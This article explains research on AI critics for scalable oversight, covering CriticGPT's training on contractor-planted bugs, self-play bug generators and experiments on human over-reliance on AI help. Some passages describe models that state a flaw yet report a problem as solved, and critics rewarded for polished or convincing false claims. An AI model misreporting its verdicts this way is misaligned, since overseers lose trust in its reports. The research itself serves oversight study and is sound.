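Only Haiku 4.5 failed to look for the flaw. Sonnet 5 looked but drew the wrong conclusion, and Fable 5.1 explained the flaw correctly but gave the wrong status. Together, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies, and in 11 of them they answered a corrected version of the problem. An engineer who read the full replies would see the corrections, but software that read only the status would record 11 solved problems. In five of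 these cases, the correction was missing from the structured part of the answer. Eight of the 12 failures came from beam-and-gauge problems, where ignoring a bad reading is fairly natural, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere. AI raters decided which replies stated the flaw, though numerical checks confirmed which problem the models had answered.

Failures to report a flaw should be easier to fix than an inability to explain it. In a second round, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12, and the older Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, up from 9. Most of Opus 4.8's misses in the first round had not mentioned the flaw, so the new format probably made it check more carefully as well as report differently. However, three of the four models tested solved fewer of the valid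 problems, with Opus 4.8 falling from 24 to 19 out of 30. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems, rather than 12, in three earlier runs with the original prompt.

Failing to look is less of a concern for a trained critic, since its whole task is to look for flaws. Failing to report still matters if developers reduce its critique to a verdict. A critique that describes a serious error but ends with "correct" would help a careful human reader, but a training reward based on that verdict would favour the flawed answer.

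### Flaws that nobody can put into words

Better prompts and report formats can't help if the flaw is impossible to articulate. People can easily tell a cat from a dog, but they struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat doesn't show a dog. A model might likewise judge a proof or a business plan from thousands of weak statistical cues, none of them convincing alone. Saunders and colleagues concede that their approach can't reveal such flaws, and that this may be a core difficulty in making AI systems trustworthy. The CD gap could then stay large however well developers train their critics.

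One response is to give up on explanations and train the generator directly on the discriminator's verdicts. This gives a better training signal if the discriminator is more accurate. But a discriminator, like a reward model, can learn its labelers' blind spots, and people can't notice this from the verdicts alone. Saunders and colleagues argue that a process people can follow is safer than one judged only by its results, particularly when the results take years to appear.

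They also describe a case in which a critic could do better than any discriminator. Suppose many programs contain a type of security vulnerability that no human knows about. No labeler would mark such a program as insecure, so a discriminator trained on those labels would not learn to flag it. A critic could still describe the vulnerability if it had learned what kinds of claims people can confirm, and a person could then test whether the attack works. The argument is speculative, and it only covers flaws that become obvious once someone points them out.

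## How CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs

A critic that imitates labelers will mostly write the critiques they would have written. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained CriticGPT with RLHF, in which people rated the model's own critiques.

This only works if people can tell a good critique from a bad one, which is hard when they don't know what is wrong with the program. A critique may contain an obscure claim that a rater can't check, or omit a serious bug that the rater missed too. Many answers also contain no serious bug, and the critic learns little from comparisons between critiques of them. So the researchers paid contractors to plant bugs in the code before anyone rated the critiques.

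### Planting the bugs

Almost all the programs came from questions and answers that OpenAI was already collecting to train ChatGPT. The researchers selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python, kept the largest block of code and discarded the surrounding text. They chose code partly because it is easier for people to settle whether a reported bug is real than whether a complaint about a conversation is fair.

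A contractor added subtle bugs to the program and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also ran a critic model on the edited program and checked that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

The check is fairly lenient. If a critic finds a bug with probability q on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − q³. A bug that the critic finds 70 percent of the time passes in about 66 percent of cases, and one that it finds 90 percent of the time still passes in 27 percent. The researchers didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both models and the research team. They replaced the contractors' critic twice during the months of data collection, so many bugs had to get past ChatGPT and many others an early CriticGPT.

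A planted bug would be a poor test if a trivial sign revealed it, such as a line in a different style. To look for such signs, the researchers trained discriminators, models that only had to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small discriminators did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that no trivial sign revealed the bugs.

The discriminators also produced a result contrary to the critique-discrimination gap. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator doesn't bring out all of a model's knowledge. The comparison favors the critic, because it uses only the discriminator's worst cases. The critic could also guess without much risk, as in the artificial tasks of 2022. Still,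 the result shows that a model may be able to name a flaw in a program that a discriminator rates as sound.

The size of the data set can be estimated from the total and average lengths of the training texts, which the researchers published. Contractors tampered with about 7,300 answers, and another 5,700 were unmodified ChatGPT answers. There were about 45,000 model-written critiques, three for each tampered answer and four for each unmodified one. McAleese and colleagues say that the "large majority" of their training data came from tampering, but by this estimate only 56 percent of the answers were tampered with.

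### What the raters were asked

After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered program. Three came from models, and the fourth was a "gold critique" made from the contractor's description of the bug. The contractor answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7 and explained the ratings in writing.

Contractors answered several questions about each critique because a critique can be good in some ways and bad in others. For example, the function for averaging a list of numbers might have only one serious fault, a planted bug that leaves out the last number. Critique A reports the bug but also falsely claims that large integers will overflow. Critique B mentions only an uninformative variable name. The ratings in this table are invented, but the questions follow the contractors' form.

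| Question | Meaning of a 7 | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the planted bug? | Definitely included | 7 | 1 |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Mentioned all of them | 7 | 1 |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | Yes | 1 | 7 |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | Yes | 7 | 1 |
| How concise is it? | Very concise | 5 | 6 |
| How good is it compared with the other critiques? | The best | 6 | 2 |

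McAleese and colleagues call the answer to the first question critique-bug inclusion and the answer to the second comprehensiveness. Both resemble recall, while the questions about nitpicks and fake problems (false alarms) are meant to show the downside of long critiques. But for these, raters judge only whether the critique contains at least one, so critiques with one false alarm and with five can get the same rating. The results therefore don't measure precision in the strict sense.

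For the overall rating, contractors had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks, but they used their own judgement to weigh these qualities. Most would presumably prefer critique A, but a contractor who had just spent half an hour looking for an overflow that didn't exist might not.

Contractors tended to rate their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, but they occasionally admitted that a model's critique was more helpful or comprehensive than theirs. More experienced reviewers rechecked 14 percent of the median contractor's tasks.

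### Why a known bug makes ratings more consistent

Two contractors comparing critiques of an ordinary faulty program may disagree because one prefers the critique that lists the most problems and the other prefers the one that explains a single problem clearly. They may also disagree because only one of them has noticed the worst bug. When both have a description of a serious bug, they can at least judge each critique by whether it mentions that bug.

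Pairs of contractors agreed far more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the programs were ordinary ChatGPT answers with low ratings, but agreed significantly more often when the programs had planted bugs and came with descriptions of the bugs. Planted bugs were also more severe on average, which might explain part of the difference.

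To test how much the planted bugs mattered, the researchers also trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted bugs and bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The researchers suspected that the inconsistent ratings had produced a worse reward model, and therefore a worse critic.

This is the best evidence for planting bugs, but it has two weaknesses. GPT-4 rather than people scored these critics, because the automated results were so bad that the researchers didn't pay for a human evaluation. And if the researchers just removed the tampered programs from the data, the critics trained without them had less than half as many programs to learn from, so some of their poor performance may have come from less data rather than worse ratings.

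### From ratings to a trained critic

The researchers then trained a reward model to predict how contractors would rank critiques overall. They trained it on all of their critique comparisons and as many of ChatGPT's ordinary preference comparisons as they could process.

The reward model was trained only on the overall rankings. The answer about the planted bug affected training only indirectly, because contractors who knew about the bug were likely to rank critiques that mentioned it highest. The method can therefore be used for tasks in which nobody can define success exactly, but it also means that CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that a model of the contractors' preferences scored highly, including any preference they had for confident or polished comments.

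CriticGPT was then trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO is based on. PPO makes critiques more likely if they score better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the critic. CriticGPT started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint as the ChatGPT version it was compared with, but was fine-tuned with less compute.

McAleese and colleagues call the model at this stage "CriticGPT (RL only)". The version they call "CriticGPT" also uses a search procedure that generates 28 critiques and shows the reader one. Some of their results apply to only one of the two versions.

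### The results of 2024

The results describe models from the first half of 2024, and OpenAI has since developed other methods. When it announced CriticGPT, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate similar models into its labeling work. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", although it had shaped OpenAI's later methods. The experiments still matter because they compared ways of training a critic, and because later projects have reused the idea of planting flaws.

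The researchers tested the critics on two sets of programs. One contained planted bugs kept out of training, and the other contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already noticed while rating its answers. Contractors compared four critiques at a time without knowing who or what had written them, and no one rated a critique they had written.

The human critiques came from contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues accept that better reviewers exist, but these were the people whose judgements OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT.

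Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs, and the models caught many more of these bugs than people did. The bugs had been chosen partly because models sometimes missed them, which should have favoured the humans. Ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors, so much of the models' advantage over people came from GPT-4's general ability rather than from training it as a critic.

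The researchers read the human critiques to find out why they did worse. They thought the main reason was that people wrote fewer comments, the next was that people often didn't know the Python library involved, and the last was that some of the bugs were very hard to find. Someone who stops after finding two problems may have missed a third through lack of patience rather than lack of skill.

On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT won 62.8 percent of comparisons with human critiques and 62.7 percent with ChatGPT's. OpenAI attributed the win over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and false alarms.

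CriticGPT's advantage is clear, but its size is less certain than it looks, because the researchers report these figures with 69 percent confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95 percent ones. Converted to 95 percent, the intervals run from roughly 58 to 67 percent against people and from 57 to 69 percent against ChatGPT.

The researchers also summarised preferences as Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. If critics A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula is:

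probability that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A win rate of 80 percent corresponds to a lead of about 241 points, and 62.8 percent to a lead of about 91, so the models' lead over people was much smaller on natural bugs. This is partly to be expected, since a person had already caught every natural bug in the test. Another reason may be that CriticGPT was trained mainly on planted bugs.

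The researchers estimate that CriticGPT's training reduced missed bugs about as much as 30 times more pretraining compute would have. To get this figure, they trained a family of GPT-4-type models of different sizes. Larger versions of ChatGPT missed fewer planted bugs, and the researchers extended this trend until it reached the miss rate of CriticGPT (RL only).

The researchers call the extrapolation behind the 30-fold figure naive, and it applies only to planted bugs. On natural bugs, CriticGPT (RL only) could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, so there the training was not equivalent to using a larger model. One reason is that CriticGPT had become more cautious and made fewer comments, with a smaller share of spurious ones. Another is that the production ChatGPT had received much more training. When the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of data and compute,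 CriticGPT (RL only) beat it on both precision and recall, even on natural bugs. This comparison is better evidence than the 30-fold figure that the critique data helped.

CriticGPT produced far more nitpicks and false alarms than people did, though substantially fewer than ChatGPT. People who used its comments while writing their own reviews produced fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than people working without it. CriticGPT could also find problems in answers, mostly to non-coding tasks, that a first rater had called "flawless".

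### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning had made the critic concise, which sometimes led it to miss bugs. McAleese and colleagues used a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) to make it look for more problems without retraining it.

CriticGPT's critiques have a fixed format, in which the model quotes a piece of the program, called a highlight, and then comments on it. FSBS exploits this format by inserting the marker that opens a quotation. The model can't end the critique there, so it has to select some code and find something to say about it. The search goes as follows:

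1. The procedure opens a highlight and has the critic write four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the two best go through to the next round.
3. The procedure removes the ending from both, opens another highlight in each, and has the critic write four continuations of each, which gives eight longer critiques. The two best of these go through again.
4. This repeats until there have been four rounds in all.

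The first round produces four critiques and the other three produce eight each, so there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 in total. All 28 are candidates for the final choice, including the short ones from the first round. The procedure picks the one with the highest value of:

reward model score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier sets how much reward-model score the procedure trades for one more highlight. Suppose the search produces one critique with a score of 2.0 and two highlights, and another with a score of 1.4 and five highlights.

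| Length modifier | Total with two highlights | Total with five highlights | Chosen critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | Two highlights |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | Two highlights |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | Five highlights |

The longer critique starts 0.6 points lower but has three more highlights, so it scores higher than the shorter one when the modifier exceeds 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2.

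Suppose the program has four real bugs. Both comments in the short critique are correct, so its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 50 percent. The long critique has three correct comments and two false alarms, so its precision is 60 percent and its recall is 75 percent. Raising the modifier from 0.1 to 0.3 adds one correct comment and two false alarms.

The reward model keeps the search from always choosing the longest critique, because a long list of bad comments should score too low to win. It offers less protection against false alarms that sound convincing. The critic was trained to write critiques that this reward model scores highly, and the search then uses the same model's scores to choose among them, so a kind of false claim that the model scores too highly can survive both steps.

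The researchers tried four values of the modifier, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights. Unless they say otherwise, their CriticGPT results use the four-highlight setting. They applied the same search to ChatGPT, whose critiques then averaged between four and seven highlights. ChatGPT became more comprehensive but never reached high precision, so search was not a substitute for training the critic.

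### Why nobody knew the best setting

FSBS lets developers choose between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, but it doesn't determine the best balance for RLHF. That depends on how often raters recognize false alarms, how common bad programs are, and how sensitive the training is to each kind of mistake.

McAleese and colleagues write that OpenAI could find the best setting for training by having a separate group of people rate programs with the critic's help at each setting, training a model on each group's ratings, and comparing the models. They considered this prohibitively expensive. The curve they published plots spurious claims against comprehensiveness but doesn't mark which point is best for training. Developers can use the curve to change the setting later without retraining the critic.

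### How planted bugs differ from natural ones

CriticGPT was meant to find the mistakes that models make by themselves, but the planted bugs it was trained on were more severe than the natural bugs in the test and harder for people to find. McAleese and colleagues noticed that CriticGPT (RL only) had adapted to the planted bugs by learning to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. A critic trained this way can get better at its test while learning to overlook ordinary mistakes.

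Planted bugs can also be too easy to find. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, November 2026) tested twelve models on two kinds of bug in the same 42 hardware designs. The real bugs came from a language model's failed attempts to write the design, and the artificial ones from automatically changing a single operator in a correct version. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8 percent). They rejected correct designs about equally often in both conditions (22 and 21 percent).

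The opposite results are compatible because CriticGPT's contractors were trying to get bugs past a critic, while Mahmud's artificial bugs came from a mechanical rule. How hard a planted bug is to find depends on how it was planted, so a critic's score on planted bugs can be higher or lower than its score on natural ones. That score also doesn't cover false alarms, which have to be measured separately.

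McAleese and colleagues suggested that models might plant more realistic bugs than people, since the models' edits should look more like a model's normal output. Later work shows that asking a model for bugs isn't enough to get realistic ones. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) create bugs in two ways. In some runs they told it to introduce a bug. In others they told it to add a feature and kept the result if the change accidentally broke an existing test.

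The deliberate bugs were concentrated in a few types, mostly faulty bookkeeping and unintended changes to shared data. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, in a mix close to that of real projects. They were also harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41 percent of them, compared with 55 percent of the deliberate ones. Training models to fix accidental bugs gave results about 2 percent better than training on other bug collections, and used half as much data.

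However, the accidental bugs weren't realistic in every respect. The changes that caused them touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 in a standard collection of real bugs. The study also trained models to repair code rather than criticise it, so it is only indirect evidence about critics.

A more ambitious approach trains the model that plants the flaws along with the model that finds them. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical reasoning. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step in a solution to contain an error, and a critic then judges the step. If the critic detects the error, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets −1, and the rewards are reversed if the critic misses the error.

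The game requires confirming that the rewritten step is wrong, so Chen and colleagues had another model finish the solution several times from the original step and from the rewritten one. They accepted the pair only if at least 75 percent of the attempts from the original step succeeded and every attempt from the rewritten step failed. This requires no human labels, but it discards errors that the other model sometimes recovers from.

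Over two rounds of the game, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 77.7 percent on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors, and from 71.0 to 75.8 percent on another human-labelled set. Since the sneaky generator hadn't planted the errors in these tests, the critic must have learned something that applies beyond the game. Both models had first been trained on human-labelled errors, which may have kept the planted ones fairly realistic.

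Without such an anchor, planted flaws can become less like real ones. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained a single model both to plant bugs and to fix them. The model earned a reward for planting bugs that it could fix on some attempts but not all. This reward encouraged difficulty but not realism, and the bugs became hard in ways that real bugs are not. As training went on, the model got better at fixing its own bugs, but after an early improvement it got worse at fixing bugs made by people.

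Choi and colleagues reduced the drift with 900 reference bugs from people and from other models. They gave the model extra reward for planting bugs that resembled these, and mixed some of the reference bugs into its repair practice. This raised the average repair rate by 7 percentage points over training without the reference bugs. The gain was 11 points on bugs written by language models and 3.4 points on bugs written or edited by people.

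A model that plants bugs can also make them too trivial. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) found that when a model was simply asked for bugs, it defaulted to superficial one-line changes. OpenAI's contractors were slower and more expensive than any of these systems, but they could understand a request for subtle bugs.

### What the experiments left open

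The programs in the CriticGPT experiments were short. Tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens, and only 5% had more than 660. The critic received a single block of code and had no access to other files. The experiments therefore didn't test whether it could find what else in a codebase depends on a change, which real code review often requires.

The experiments also didn't test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help would train a better ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues measured the critiques and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They mention that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and if it makes the same mistake for every rater, the mistakes won't average out.

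In a related set-up, *EnGRICH* (2026) trained a reward model on critiques written by people, then used it to train a small language model. The language model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 15.2 to 21.4, compared with 19.2 when the reward model had learned from outcomes alone. This suggests that critiques can help improve the final model. But these critiques came from people and went to a reward model, so the result doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have improved if its raters had read CriticGPT's critiques.

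## How people use and over-rely on AI help when judging answers

A critic can only improve a rater's judgement if the rater keeps its correct comments and rejects its false alarms. McAleese and colleagues tested this by giving some contractors a draft review written by CriticGPT. The contractors often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often edited them or added their own.

The deletions were useful. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors who had CriticGPT's draft wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and their critiques had fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but no setting of its search procedure balanced comprehensiveness and spurious comments as well.

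It is harder to tell why contractors added so little. CriticGPT may have left few bugs to find, or contractors may have stopped looking because the form was already full. The second would be an example of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that people with this bias follow incorrect advice and miss problems that the aid didn't flag. A person using a critic might therefore accept a false alarm, or overlook a bug because no comment mentions it. Developers can also miss bugs when they trust an automatic code review that reports no problems.

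### A second look at "flawless" answers

CriticGPT (RL only) also reviewed a large sample of answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. McAleese and colleagues also had people re-rate "flawless" answers without a critique, and these raters gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time.

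The 24 percent covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so it doesn't show that critiques made reviewers four times better at finding problems. Suppose a second rater without help would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers (6 percent). If the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60, the same rater would mark down 24 percent of the flagged answers without reading any critiques. No real critic sorts answers that well, but the example shows that choosing which answers to review could account for much of the difference. Choosing them well would still be useful. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers caught more problems, and saw fewer hallucinated ones, when they started with the critiques that the reward model scored highest.

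The critiques may also have led some reviewers to mark down good answers. The reviewers didn't accept everything in the critiques, since they reported no such serious problem in 76 percent of cases. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show the same flagged answers to one group with the critiques and another without them, and have experts decide which ratings were right.

### Losing the corrections that matter

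To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know when the AI was wrong and how well people would have done without it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with reliable answers. For some questions, people judged whether a model was lying or whether a robot's plan was safe. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

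The help took two forms, neither of them a critique. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in its high-confidence answers, which raters could change.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Pre-filled subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
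| Accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly moved because people gained where the model was right and lost where it was wrong. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, then:

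change in accuracy = *a* × (gain where the model is right) − (1 − *a*) × (loss where it is wrong)

Sonnet alone was right 65.3 percent of the time, so accuracy changed by 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or about −0.8 points. If Sonnet had been right 90 percent of the time and the gain and loss had stayed the same, accuracy would have risen by about 5 points, although people would still have corrected far fewer of its mistakes. A higher average is therefore poor evidence that people can supervise a model, because they can improve on its answers only by catching its errors.

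Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. On the lie-detection questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11 percent of the raters who picked a listed answer picked the right one. Accuracy on unsafe robot plans fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with candidate answers and to 84.9 percent with subtasks. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96 percent of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

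These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no records showing that they assigned people at random. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways. They also classified questions by whether the model was right when it answered alone, but the advice a rater saw may have differed from that answer. On two of the eight sets of questions, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

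An earlier experiment suggests that people don't always lose accuracy where the model is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people two candidate answers to questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's own 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong. The smaller rise was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the help made people better at catching the AI's mistakes.

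Critiques may work differently, because they give the rater something to check rather than something to copy. But a rater who believes a false alarm, or who assumes an answer is good because the critic flagged nothing, still fails to correct the critic's mistake.

### Help that was accurate and easy to check

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking whether a debt collector's claim meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that says whether each requirement is satisfied and cites quotations or tables from the case files. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, allowing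 up to ten minutes per case.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26 percent faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on cases that students without help judged correctly. The gains from following correct advice outweighed these losses.

The results differ from those of Shi and colleagues partly because the assistant made few errors for students to accept. Alone, it was right about 93 percent of the time, averaged over the seven requirements in the study. Its advice was also easy to check. To confirm the date of a debtor's last payment, a student could open the cited page instead of searching about 55 pages of files. This fits a finding cited in *Trusting the Tool* that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task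 alone.

The experiment can't show how much the citations contributed, because everyone who saw a recommendation also saw its citations. It is also weaker evidence about catching defects than about overall accuracy, since most claims met most requirements. Students improved most at spotting requests for more money than the original complaint had asked for. They caught 61 percent of these 18 defects without help and 94 percent with it. For the other requirements, the number of defects caught changed by only one or two.

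Experts who rated teaching videos were more reluctant to follow the AI. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score 12 videos on ten aspects of teaching, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

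The experts said they disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct scores. But they revised only 21 percent of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17 percent where it was correct. If a rating was already accurate, the expert was right to leave it alone after seeing a planted error. The low revision rate matters more when the AI was right and the expert was wrong. In one video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

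On the scores nobody had tampered with, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's output. Part of this improvement may come from rating the videos a second time, which the study can't rule out because no group did so without the AI. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used references based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

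### When raters read critiques

Few experiments give people written critiques and measure whether their judgements improve. The 2022 summary experiment is still one of the better ones. Labelers found more planted flaws with help, and the precision of their critiques barely changed.

In their work on recursive self-critiquing, Wen and colleagues had people answer difficult mathematics and English questions with help from Qwen models. One group saw two AI answers to each question, another also saw two AI critiques comparing those answers, and another saw all of this plus critiques of the critiques.

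| Test and model | Answering alone | With AI answers | With answers and critiques | With critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72-billion-parameter model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7-billion-parameter model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. The critiques added between 1.6 and 7.8 points, and the extra layer of critiques lowered accuracy in all three cases. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per test, which would mean the critiques added one, two and five correct answers. People became more confident when they saw the critiques, even where accuracy rose by only a question or two. These totals don't separate cases where the critiques were right from those where they were wrong, so they can't show how much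 people over-relied on the critiques.

Critiques can also make raters' scores more alike. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the ratings, but the trial was too small to establish this. The experts in the teaching-video study also agreed more with each other after seeing the AI's scores, which is an improvement only if the AI is right.

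### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of help in a fact-checking task. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and one group worked without the assistant.

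The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right on about 60 percent of them, while raters working alone were right on 69 percent. This makes the test demanding, because raters who simply followed the assistant would have done worse than they would have without it.

| What raters saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
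|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

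Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict reached 86 percent accuracy when the AI was right, the highest of any group. But their accuracy fell so much when the AI was wrong that their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve, even though they had read several warnings that it could be wrong or misleading. Only showing search results with selected quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent.

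The harm from showing reasoning with a verdict is well supported (p < 0.001). The benefit of showing only evidence is less certain, because evidence alone was the best of nine kinds of help and its p-value was 0.023. In a later round, after raters had practiced, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and showing only evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output with verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall. This matters for AI companies because their raters do similar tasks for months.

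A typical critique resembles the more harmful kinds of help because it states a conclusion and argues for it. These results suggest giving raters the evidence without the conclusion. For example, a critic could show that ChatGPT's `/safedir` function opens `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` and let the rater decide whether this is a flaw. But a critic may not have such evidence for every flaw, and Jain and colleagues tested fact-checking rather than code review.

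They also tried limiting when people relied on the AI. The AI's verdict stood when it was confident, and people judged the rest using evidence. This reached 91.3 percent accuracy on the full set, compared with 87.7 for the AI alone and 89.3 when people judged without help. Some of the gain may be due to practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part in this one. The method also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of dividing the work like this on their own questions. Even with the best rule for each, the combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

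### Judging first and making corrections easy

Another proposed remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Committing first may also explain why the experts in the teaching-video study revised so few scores, although that study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

Judging a question before seeing the AI's answer isn't enough when people can't check that answer well. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online.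 Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

The guidance didn't improve accuracy. Participants with it got 73 percent of the questions right, and those without it got 74 percent. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so accepting all its answers would have worked at least as well as researching each question for 20 minutes.

The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many participants treated a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the answer. The guidance may have been too weak to prevent this. Experts thought only 39 percent of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. A critique that names a specific error might do better, but a model can't write one for an error it doesn't detect. Everyone in the experiment judged first, so it doesn't show whether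 over-reliance would have been worse if they hadn't.

The effort needed to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task in which they checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to supply the right figure after flagging a wrong one, they made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who had said they were sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they may also have differed in other ways.

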